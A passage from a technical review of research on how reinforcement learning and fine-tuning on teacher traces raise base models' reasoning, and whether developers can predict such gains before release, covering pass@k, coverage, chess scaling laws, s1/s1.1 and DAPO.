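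The chosen style was usually the most accurate one, but not always. Zhao and colleagues pretrained two small models on the same two styles of code, with twice as much of one style in the second model's data. Before reinforcement learning, the models used the styles in similar proportions. Afterwards, the first settled on the more accurate style and the second on the less accurate one, and the second model's accuracy fell. A developer therefore can't assume a trial run on one model will predict the result for a larger model or one with a slightly different data mix.

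### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much exposure to a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can help there. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on computer-generated word problems. The same calculation could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about schools in a city. A problem's difficulty was the number of arithmetic operations it required. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out most lucky guesses.

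The pretraining data had zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a small share of school problems with only two operations. The team then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length. If the pretraining data had no school problems, or only 0.1%, the trained model still failed on the longer school problems, even with 128 attempts. With 1%, it could solve even some with 20 operations. It had apparently learned to handle long calculations from the zoo problems, and needed only basic familiarity with the school setting to use that skill there.

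The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, and the model then improved on them even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning worked well only if about 10% of its problems were set in schools. That 1% is about 100 million tokens, over 20 times the size of s1's dataset. A large base model's pretraining data covers schools, zoos and most other everyday subjects, so total lack of exposure is probably a problem mainly for obscure procedures.

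Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning problems. After pretraining on problems with up to 10 operations, the model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 but almost never those with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both ranges. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model earned too few rewards. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, because it was already nearly perfect.

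The team uses this to explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain at high k on standard mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues found new skills in an artificial task that pretraining barely covers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from very small models trained only on these word problems.

### Complete solutions and single skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements for predicting how reinforcement learning will affect a model. The first, full-solution support, is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution. A tester estimates it with pass@K, using as many attempts as the budget allows, and reads some successful attempts to check that they aren't lucky guesses.

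The other measurement, primitive coverage, is how reliably the model performs each step when told which step to take and given the correct starting point. The tester divides a correct solution by a person, a program or a stronger model into steps and measures the model's success rate q on each. For a solution with m steps,

coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Qu defines a model's coverage as its lowest success rate on any step, because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. A model that succeeds on three steps 95%, 90% and 20% of the time has a coverage of 20%.

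| Complete solutions | Single steps | Qu's term | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common enough to sample | Reliable | Amplification | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Too rare | Reliable | Composition-limited | Examples that combine steps, or rewards for partial progress |
| Too rare | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Mid-training or fine-tuning on the missing steps |
| Common enough to sample | Unreliable | Diagnostic mismatch | Checking the measurements |

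A diagnostic mismatch may mean that the model uses a different method from the reference solution or has memorised the answer. The categories have no sharp boundaries. Qu recommends setting the cut-offs before training but gives no principled way to choose them.

Qu also suggests a way to test whether the model struggles to put the steps together. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the probability that it finishes correctly. H(0) is its success rate without help. If H(0) is 1% and H(2) is 60%, the model can usually complete the later steps but rarely reaches them by itself.

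### The string experiment

Qu tested these ideas with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each test problem chained two to four operations and included both F and G.

Qu fine-tuned three small models either on F alone or on F and G in separate problems. Qu then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of mixed chains. Qu sampled every copy 64 times on each of 150 new problems, then trained it with the same GRPO procedure, using three random seeds. GRPO rewarded an attempt only if every step was right. The table gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning, then pass@1 before and after, all in percent.

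| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F only, then 100 chains | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F only, then 300 chains | 3.3; 0.3 → 17.2 | 2.0; 0.1 → 23.4 | 9.3; 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 → 47.6 | 0.0; 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 18.0; 6.4 → 45.2 | 63.3; 54.8 → 97.9 | 7.3; 4.6 → 31.1 |
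| F and G, then 300 chains | 89.3; 75.1 → 98.8 | 98.7; 96.0 → 98.9 | 53.3; 19.2 → 86.8 |

The copies trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any test chains before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen copies. After 100 example chains, the same models solved some problems, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 to 45.2% and 31.1%.

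Gemma is the exception, since it reached 47.6% without any example chains. Qu found in its training logs that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail about 64% of the time, so its score of zero was misleading. After training, Gemma's pass@64 was only 50.0%, barely above its pass@1. Apparently it had mastered either about half the chains, or all of them in some runs and few in others.

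The results favor full-solution support over primitive coverage as a predictor. After 300 example chains, the models initially trained only on F still almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. But they sometimes used G correctly inside a chain, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known. Coverage may matter more for fine-tuning, because 100 example chains helped every model that already knew G and none that didn't.

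Other results also suggest that models need to practise combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills didn't carry over to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the single skills. This agrees with *OMEGA* but not with the Countdown results of Park and colleagues. A possible explanation, on Qu's account, is that their models already produced some complete solutions that training could reward.

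Qu's fine-tuning may have made chaining look harder than it would be for an ordinary model. A model trained only on single operations may learn to stop after one, so the example chains may have partly been undoing that habit. Qu also warns that the models are small and that real mathematics rarely divides into two known operations. The numbers of examples are therefore specific to this task.

### Traces a model can learn from

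A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's traces doesn't have to find solutions itself, but it still has to be able to learn from the teacher's. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected two larger models' solutions to about 12,000 MATH problems. For each problem, they put the solution to which the student assigned the highest probability in one training set and the one with the lowest probability in another. They then trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each set.

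After one pass through the data, students of every size did better with the more familiar solutions. After five passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter student still did, scoring 57.6% on MATH500 with the familiar solutions and 44.4% with the unfamiliar ones. But the two largest students now did better with the unfamiliar solutions, the 7-billion-parameter one on six of ten tests and the 8-billion-parameter one on nine. Many of those leads were small, and the team reported the best of 20 saved versions for each test.

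Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but better pretraining could explain part of it. The 7-billion-parameter student was the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the largest student came from the newer Qwen3 family. Bansal and colleagues also found that adding mathematical text helped reinforcement learning more than making the model larger did. Whatever the cause, the same traces can be too unfamiliar for one student and useful to another, and a student may need several passes over them before it benefits.

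### Latent within what budget?

Whether an ability counts as latent depends on the model, the task and the training budget. Gemma succeeds about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test with 1,024 attempts would usually find no successes, but a reinforcement-learning run as long as Zeng and colleagues' would produce nearly 40, even if the rate didn't improve during training.

Reinforcement learning that fails on its own can work when the model is also given outside examples. The Qwen2.5 copy that could already perform F and G gained nothing from reinforcement learning alone, but it reached 86.8% when it was also given 300 example chains. The examples showed how to chain the two operations, and reinforcement learning made the chaining reliable, so the finished ability was partly latent and partly added.

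A short program can generate any number of such examples for string problems, but worked solutions to a difficult research problem require an expert or a stronger model. The examples may not always have to be correct, though. In Countdown, Claude's failed solutions prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as its successful ones did, so an outsider who can't solve the problems may sometimes still be able to demonstrate a useful habit.

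## Can reasoning after training be predicted before release?

A developer that could forecast the effect of cheap reasoning training from measurements of the base model wouldn't have to try every recipe an outsider might use. Pretraining loss is the easiest measurement to try, because developers already record it during training. Sampling many attempts from the base model takes more compute but tests reasoning directly. The developer can also run the cheap training itself.

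### A scaling law from chess

Pretraining many versions of an ordinary language model costs too much for most experiments, and its training text is too varied to control. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check), so the vocabulary had only 81 tokens.

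The games contain moves but no reasoning, so the team next fine-tuned the models on artificial reasoning traces. Each trace listed several ways a position might continue, then chose the best one. One of the team's own pretrained models had proposed the continuations, so the traces stayed close to what such a model would already play. Finally, the team trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles. The models made eight attempts at each puzzle, and an attempt earned a reward only if every move matched the solution.

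For the main analysis, the team ran reinforcement learning on 36 saved models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, which had seen different amounts of pretraining. The score was pass@1 on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Within each run, the score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of C, the computing used for reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R_ref + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

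R_ref is the score at a chosen reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. The straight line approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve. Scores must level off eventually, but most runs ended before they did.

R_ref depended very strongly on pretraining loss. With C_ref set at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the rank correlation was −0.99, so models with lower loss almost always had a higher R_ref. With C_ref at 10¹⁶, it was −0.93. A curve fitted to loss explained 98% of the variation in R_ref, but only 70% of the variation in scores before reinforcement learning. A developer would therefore have forecast R_ref better from loss alone than from those earlier scores.

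The slope B depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. For the same number of tokens, larger models improved slightly faster.

### A worked prediction

For C_ref = 10²⁰, Shen and colleagues fitted the curve

R_ref = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L)

where L is the pretraining loss. For a model with a loss of 0.50, the exponent is −6.425 and the curve gives 0.242, a score of about 24%. Their fit for scores before reinforcement learning puts the same model at about 10%.

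Predicting the score at other amounts of computing requires the slope. The team doesn't print its full formula for B, but it gives a second curve for C_ref = 10¹⁹, which is 0.0257 + 157.50 × e^(−13.57L). At a loss of 0.50, this gives 20.4%, compared with 24.2% at 10²⁰, so a typical model with that loss gains about 3.8 points from a tenfold increase in computing. With 10¹⁸ operations, the predicted score is 24.2 + 3.8 × (18 − 20), or 16.6%. The team's separate curve for 10¹⁸ also gives 16.6%.

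Small differences in loss change the predicted score considerably. At 10²⁰ operations, the prediction is 43% for a loss of 0.45 but 24% for a loss of 0.50. An error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the prediction for the first model by nearly 3 points, and the team's estimates of loss from model size and number of training tokens were typically off by about that much.

The team tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the left-out model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they had to estimate the loss as well. When they left out every run of the largest model size (680 million parameters), the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points. The 4.8-point error is the most relevant to a developer whose new model is larger than any it has studied.

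The law was better at predicting how high a run would score than how its score would change along the way. With estimated losses, the predicted curve for the median run fitted worse than a flat line at that run's average. The team points out that this comparison is harsh because some runs hardly rose at all, but it also found the slope much noisier than R_ref.

### Easy and hard puzzles

In chess, the team could also measure how reinforcement learning changed the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that already ranked highly. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost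 none to the right one. After reinforcement learning, the right move was the most probable, though another wrong move still had considerable probability.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing preferences, as power sampling does by raising probabilities to the power α. For a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps, the best single value of α, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the change in the move probabilities by the team's measure. The changes varied too much from position to position for one exponent to describe them.

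This is good evidence against uniform sharpening, but weaker evidence that the training created new abilities. A move with a 1% probability counts as nearly absent here, yet it has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. In all but the smallest of the four sizes, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, while more pretraining raised it. Repeated sampling may therefore have been able to find many of the "discovered" moves before reinforcement learning.

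### The same test in mathematics

The team then tested whether the pattern holds for language. They pretrained an OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions from different points in the run, fine-tuned each on written solutions to mathematics problems, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions that had seen more tokens improved faster.

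All 14 versions came from a single training run, so loss fell and nearly every ability improved as the token count rose. Ranking the versions by token count would have given the same order as ranking them by loss. The result doesn't show that loss can rank models trained on different data or by different companies. Shen and colleagues warn against reading the chess figures as numerical predictions for language models, whose reasoning also depends on knowledge of the world.

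A developer would also need results from earlier reinforcement-learning runs to fit such a curve, because loss alone doesn't give a score. A company with a series of similar models could collect those results, but an outside tester with one downloaded model could not.

### Equal loss, different chances of success

Even within one family, two models with the same loss can respond differently to later training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain this through coverage, which describes how much probability a model gives to good responses. They define a coverage profile

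Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from a reference distribution π of good responses, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of good responses whose probability under the model is at least N times too low. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it means that fewer good responses are out of reach.

The loss on whole responses is the average logarithm of that ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every model. The coverage profile measures how often the ratio is large. An average can hide a few very bad cases, as in this invented example of four problems with exactly one good solution each.

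| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the solution, problems 1 to 3 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the solution, problem 4 | 1/16 | 1/8,192 |
| Average loss per solution | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Cov₆₄ | 0% | 25% |
| Pass@1 | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Pass@64 | 98.4% | 75.2% |

The average losses are equal because model B's three losses of 1 bit and one of 13 bits also average 4. On an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, B would score about six times as high as A. But in reinforcement learning with groups of 64 attempts, A would nearly always produce a correct attempt to learn from on each problem, while B would almost never produce one on the fourth, so B could easily end up behind A after training.

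Loss is even harder to interpret for long reasoning traces, because small errors add up over thousands of tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N can't exceed the model's total excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible) divided by ln(N/e). If a model's excess is only 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 5,000-token trace is 50 nats. For N = 64 the limit is then about 16, which is uninformative because Cov_N is a share and can't exceed 1 anyway.

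In experiments with small models on a graph-reasoning task, excess loss grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not get worse. During one training run, loss kept improving while coverage sometimes deteriorated. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than loss did when N was large.

Loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a coin lands heads on average once in 1,000 tosses, and a model is trained on 100 tosses. Those tosses will probably include no heads, so the model may give heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, although it misses only one outcome in 1,000. Chen and colleagues show that next-token prediction often gives a model good coverage even when its total loss is high. Their theorems assume that some model of the chosen type can match the data exactly, which developers can't count on.

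A developer usually can't calculate coverage, because nobody knows the true probability of each good response. As a practical substitute, the developer can measure pass@k on problems with known answers.

### Comparing losses between models

Published losses are also hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models need 800 bits to encode the same page. If one splits the page into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses are 4 and 3.2 bits per token, though they predict the page equally well. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

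Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model's average loss depends on which held-out text the tester chose. Loss on a fixed collection of worked solutions would be more relevant to reasoning. But if one developer's training data contained those solutions, its model would have a low loss on them because it had already seen them. The chess models avoided these difficulties because they shared a vocabulary, a source of games and a held-out set.

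### When a better score leads to a worse model

Developers often fine-tune several versions of a model on reasoning traces, then apply reinforcement learning to the one that scores best. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this version is still the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models, starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and used more than a million GPU-hours.

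Some experiments varied how many traces a model saw and how many times it went through them. Others varied which traces it saw, for example only the shortest. The models were then trained with GRPO, and their average accuracy was measured on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Scores measured before reinforcement learning were often misleading. Training on the same traces eight times gave better early scores than training on them twice, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest traces brought quick gains but a lower final score than training on a random selection. For the Qwen3 model, fine-tuning raised the early score substantially without improving the final one, and too many passes over the traces lowered the final score.

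Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors: the fine-tuned model's loss on reasoning traces held back from training, and pass@64, estimated from 256 attempts per problem. They fitted a straight line to half of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table gives R², the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions explained.

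| What varied | Starting model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of traces and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of traces | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | not used | 0.92 |
| Choice of traces | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | not used | 0.98 |

The largest gain in R² was 0.50, from held-out loss on the Mistral models, but that figure is uncertain because the results varied a lot between random splits. Pass@64 was more consistent at ranking the models correctly. Its rank correlation with the final scores was at least 0.92 in all four comparisons, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1.

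The team couldn't use held-out loss to compare different selections of traces, because a model trained on short traces will predict long ones less well. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the answers are correct. Bansal and colleagues, working with models they had pretrained themselves, also found that pass@k before reinforcement learning tracked the result afterwards.

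These are some of the best tests of prediction so far, but they compared versions of the same starting model, so they don't show that a pass@64 of 60% means the same thing for a Llama model as for a Mistral one. The team left Qwen3 out of the table's calculations because its versions all finished with similar scores. To predict a score rather than just a ranking, a developer would again need some completed reinforcement-learning runs to fit the line.

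### Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B about a week after OpenAI announced o1. A tester couldn't have run the s1 or LIMO recipe then, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and the reasoning models that later served as teachers weren't available yet. But pass@k, majority voting and reinforcement learning were already established methods, and later experiments on the same weights show roughly what a tester would have found with each.

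Pretraining loss would have been of little use for predicting reasoning scores, because nobody had fitted a curve relating the two for models of this kind. Alibaba could have compared the new model's loss with that of its own older models on the same mathematical text. A large improvement would have been a reason to test further, but Alibaba couldn't have used it to predict an AIME score.

Majority voting would have given false reassurance. When Muennighoff and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 answers from the instruct model, it still scored below s1-32B. Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Yue and colleagues avoided voting for this reason, since they wanted to know whether a model could produce a correct solution at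 all.

Pass@k would have been the clearest warning. Yue and colleagues compared the raw Qwen2.5-32B with a version that scored about 50% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. The raw model again overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts. Giving the model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, or 30,720 in total, would cost about $240 at the cost per attempt implied by Zeng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run.

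A sceptical tester might still have dismissed the result, since blind guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in that many attempts. Reading the solutions would have helped to tell reasoning from guessing. Yue and colleagues print one by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about filling a grid of six cells with digits, so that the numbers read along its rows add up to 999 and those read down its columns add up to 99. The model clearly didn't guess the answer. It set up the equations, reduced them to three digits that sum to 8 and correctly counted 45 possibilities, though it skipped a short argument about carrying.

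Leaked problems were another reason for doubt. AIME 2024 had been public for more than seven months when Alibaba released the model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, given only the first 80% of each question, correctly answered 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems and 3.3% of AIME 2025 problems. The difference is only five problems versus one, so it may be partly due to chance. An outside tester in September 2024 could not have made this comparison, because AIME 2025 did not exist yet, and would have needed to write new problems. Alibaba could have searched its own training data for leaked problems instead.

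Even a sound pass@k result would not have let the tester predict the score after training. On the competition problems that Yue and colleagues held out, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 69.1%, but its pass@1 was only 23.8% to 28.1% after training with one of six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The high pass@256 showed that the model had much latent capability for training to bring out, but the algorithms of 2025 brought out less than half of it.

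### What a short training run would have found

A small reinforcement-learning run could easily have understated the potential of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes training the model with PPO on 918 old AIME problems, with an added reward for exploration and no reasoning traces from a teacher model. Its score rose from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, or from four problems to seven, and from 81.6% to 83.2% on MATH500. A tester with only these numbers might reasonably have concluded that cheap training did little for this model. Muennighoff and colleagues had measured 26.7% on AIME 2024 for the same model without further training, which is higher than its score here after PPO.

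Longer training runs on the raw base model produced much larger gains, though their size depended on the recipe. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that ordinary GRPO took Qwen2.5-32B from near 0% to 30% on AIME 2024. The team then changed the algorithm one step at a time. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it, and each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

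| Change to the training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore attempts cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise very long attempts gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of the attempt | 42% |
| Replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50% |

None of these changes taught the model any new mathematics. The first, for instance, stopped the training from penalizing sound reasoning just because it exceeded the length limit. The last ensured that every problem in a batch had both successful and failed attempts to learn from. The changes may depend on one another, so the table doesn't show what each would contribute alone.

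The weights that scored 50% in March 2025 were trained from a base model that Alibaba had published six months earlier. A tester who ran ordinary GRPO on that base model in September 2024, with the same data and compute, would probably have got about 30%. That score would have been accurate for the recipe but far below what outsiders would soon get from the base model.

A tester could perhaps have got further by using demonstrations written by an ordinary chatbot. Gandhi and colleagues later used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, to write demonstrations of checking and backtracking for Llama. Nobody seems to have tried this on Qwen2.5-32B at the time, so its effect there is unknown.

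### Running the cheap recipe before release

A developer today can run these recipes itself, with teachers that didn't exist in 2024, for a small fraction of the cost of building the model. Fine-tuning once on s1's 1,000 examples and once on the full 59,000 costs about $1,100 at $2.75 per GPU-hour. Adding a reinforcement-learning run like the $6,300 one by Zeng and colleagues brings the total to about $7,400, less than 0.3% of what the Allen Institute for AI spent training Olmo 3. Evaluation and the teacher's traces cost extra.

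The result from one recipe is only a lower limit on what outsiders could achieve, because another recipe may do better. For Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary GRPO reached 60% of an improved version's score. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where *FIPO* (2026) reports 22% on AIME 2024 with GRPO, 36% with the *DAPO* recipe and 40% with its own newer method. The differences were much smaller on AIME 2025, where *FIPO*'s method scored 19%, so better recipes may matter less on problems the model can't have seen.

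Two models are too few for a general rule, but a developer could reasonably plan for outsiders to reach nearly twice the score of its first simple run. The base model's pass@k isn't a firm upper limit. Cai and colleagues alternated fine-tuning on a few teacher solutions with GRPO, and raised the pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B by 12.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.9 on AIME 2025. Ordinary GRPO lowered the AIME 2024 score by 13.3 points and left the AIME 2025 score unchanged.

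Comparing training on a teacher's traces with reinforcement learning alone, using several random seeds for each, would help separate what the teacher supplied from what the model could find by itself. The separation would be imperfect because the two methods also differ in other ways.

The developer can save the model at several points during reinforcement learning and plot its score against the logarithm of the compute used, as in the chess experiments. If the line is still rising when the money runs out, the final score underestimates what the model could reach with more training. Even if the line is flat, the score may still rise later, because improvement can speed up late in a run, as Hu and colleagues found.

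When the cheap run brings little improvement, pass@k can help explain why. A high pass@k suggests a problem with the training, so the developer should try another recipe before drawing any conclusion. If pass@k is near zero, Qu's test of single steps can show what is missing, and excess description length can indicate how much the model absorbed from a set of examples.

These tests cover only what the developer thinks to measure. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer at almost no cost. Kang and colleagues note that their predictors still need testing on coding, science and tasks that require many actions. For abilities such as planning an experiment, both pass@k and reinforcement learning require a reliable test of success, and building one may cost far more than the training run.

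## What can outsiders add after release, and at what cost?

A developer can run every known recipe before release and still underestimate what outsiders will later do with a better teacher model. The teacher's effect is clearest when outsiders change nothing else.

### The same questions with a different teacher

Seven days after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1. They kept the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. Without budget forcing, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 92.6% to 94.4% on MATH500 and from 56.6% to 60.6% on GPQA Diamond. The largest change was on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or seven more problems. Budget forcing had helped s1 solve a few more problems on the two AIME exams, but it did not help s1.1 solve any more. Perhaps R1's traces had already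 taught the model to check its work as much as was useful.

The gain on AIME 2024 is only two problems, but a re-test suggests the difference is larger. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave each model eight attempts per problem. The starting model averaged 14.6%, s1 35.8% and s1.1 56.3%. In this test, changing the teacher raised the average about as much as the original fine-tuning had.

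The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 examples that differed only in which model wrote the solutions. Trained on mathematics questions, the student averaged 71.6% on three mathematics tests when QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, 64.8% when R1 did, and 49.0% when Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did. Yet R1 itself beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

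Guha and colleagues also tested a version of s1's dataset with reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting model scored 87.0% on MATH500 and 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, only about 3 points above the starting model on each. With R1's traces, the scores were 95.4% and 63.6%. The improvement from the same thousand questions therefore depended heavily on which model wrote the traces.

This counts against the claim that fine-tuning "just activates" reasoning. If the examples only had to prompt the model to use an ability it already had, the choice between capable teachers should matter much less. The students also don't seem to be copying their teachers' mathematical skill, because then R1 would have taught better than QwQ. They probably learn a way of working, and some ways suit a particular student better than others. QwQ and the student both come from Alibaba, so QwQ's traces may have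 been more familiar to the student, and Dang and colleagues found that familiar traces can help a small model.

A good teacher seems to help partly by supplying long reasoning traces. When Guha and colleagues removed the self-reflection from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.0% to 5.0%. Because the edit removed 97% of the text, the result doesn't show that reflection itself was what mattered. Dropping traces longer than 8,192 tokens and leaving the rest intact also lowered the score, to 22.0%, but it left fewer training examples.

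### What s1 really cost

The usual figure for s1, about 7 H100 GPU-hours, covers only the final training run. Choosing the 1,000 examples also took 59,000 Gemini traces and about 103,000 attempts by Qwen models, each of which Claude graded. Muennighoff and colleagues describe at least seven other fine-tuned models, including one trained on all 59,000 examples. Together, these runs took roughly 440 GPU-hours, more than 60 times the usual figure. That total excludes testing, any unpublished failures and the labour of ten authors.

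Training a teacher model like R1 costs far more still. Finding a good recipe can also be expensive. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find theirs.

Someone who copies the method pays almost none of this, because the s1 team published its data and code. An outsider who wants new data can also skip most of the selection. Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model on 1,000 long R1 traces from different areas of mathematics, without s1's filters for difficulty and quality. The resulting model averaged 55.7% on AIME 2024, almost the same as s1.1. Guha and colleagues found that asking the teacher for 16 solutions to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, and that removing wrong answers brought no significant gain.

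An outsider with access to R1 could get a result like s1.1's with about a thousand teacher calls and roughly 7 GPU-hours. The resources needed to copy a result are the relevant measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a single published success makes the method available to everyone.

### Where a thousand examples stop being enough

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers by how well six models had done on them. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, in percent. The two OpenThinker models come from the OpenThoughts project and have the same starting model as s1.

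| Model | Training traces | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 96.9 | 58.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | About 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
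| DeepSeek-R1 | Not comparable | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

Training on a thousand R1 traces was enough for the medium problems, while performance on the hard ones kept improving up to a million traces. The way the problems were sorted partly guarantees this pattern, because a problem counted as medium if models trained on small datasets solved it more than half the time. Sun and colleagues' own training runs are a fairer test, since the models they produced were not used to sort the problems.

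In these runs, training on 100 traces lowered the starting model's overall score from 14.6% to 8.3%. It rose to 31.3% with 200 traces, 45.0% with 500 and 55.7% with 1,000. Going from 1,000 traces to 10,000 added another 11 points, nearly all of them on hard problems, and 20,000 did no better than 10,000. Careful selection helped less than quantity. When the team picked about 1,000 traces for their similarity to the hard test problems, which is an unfair advantage, accuracy on those problems rose from 28.4% to 33.6%. Doubling the number of ordinary traces raised it to 38.5%.

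Sun and colleagues think models fail hard problems mainly because errors build up over many steps. They split one geometry problem into four parts and tested each separately. s1.1 got each of the first three parts right in at least seven of eight attempts, but the last part in only three. It also solved the whole problem in three of eight attempts. QwQ-32B got the last part right seven times and solved the whole problem six times. If they are right, extra traces mostly make the model more reliable at steps it can already perform some of the time.

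They also suggest that models trained on small datasets could solve as many problems as R1 given enough attempts, but the comparison gave those models 32 attempts and R1 only eight. With eight attempts each, s1.1 solved about 78% of the problems and R1 solved 90%.

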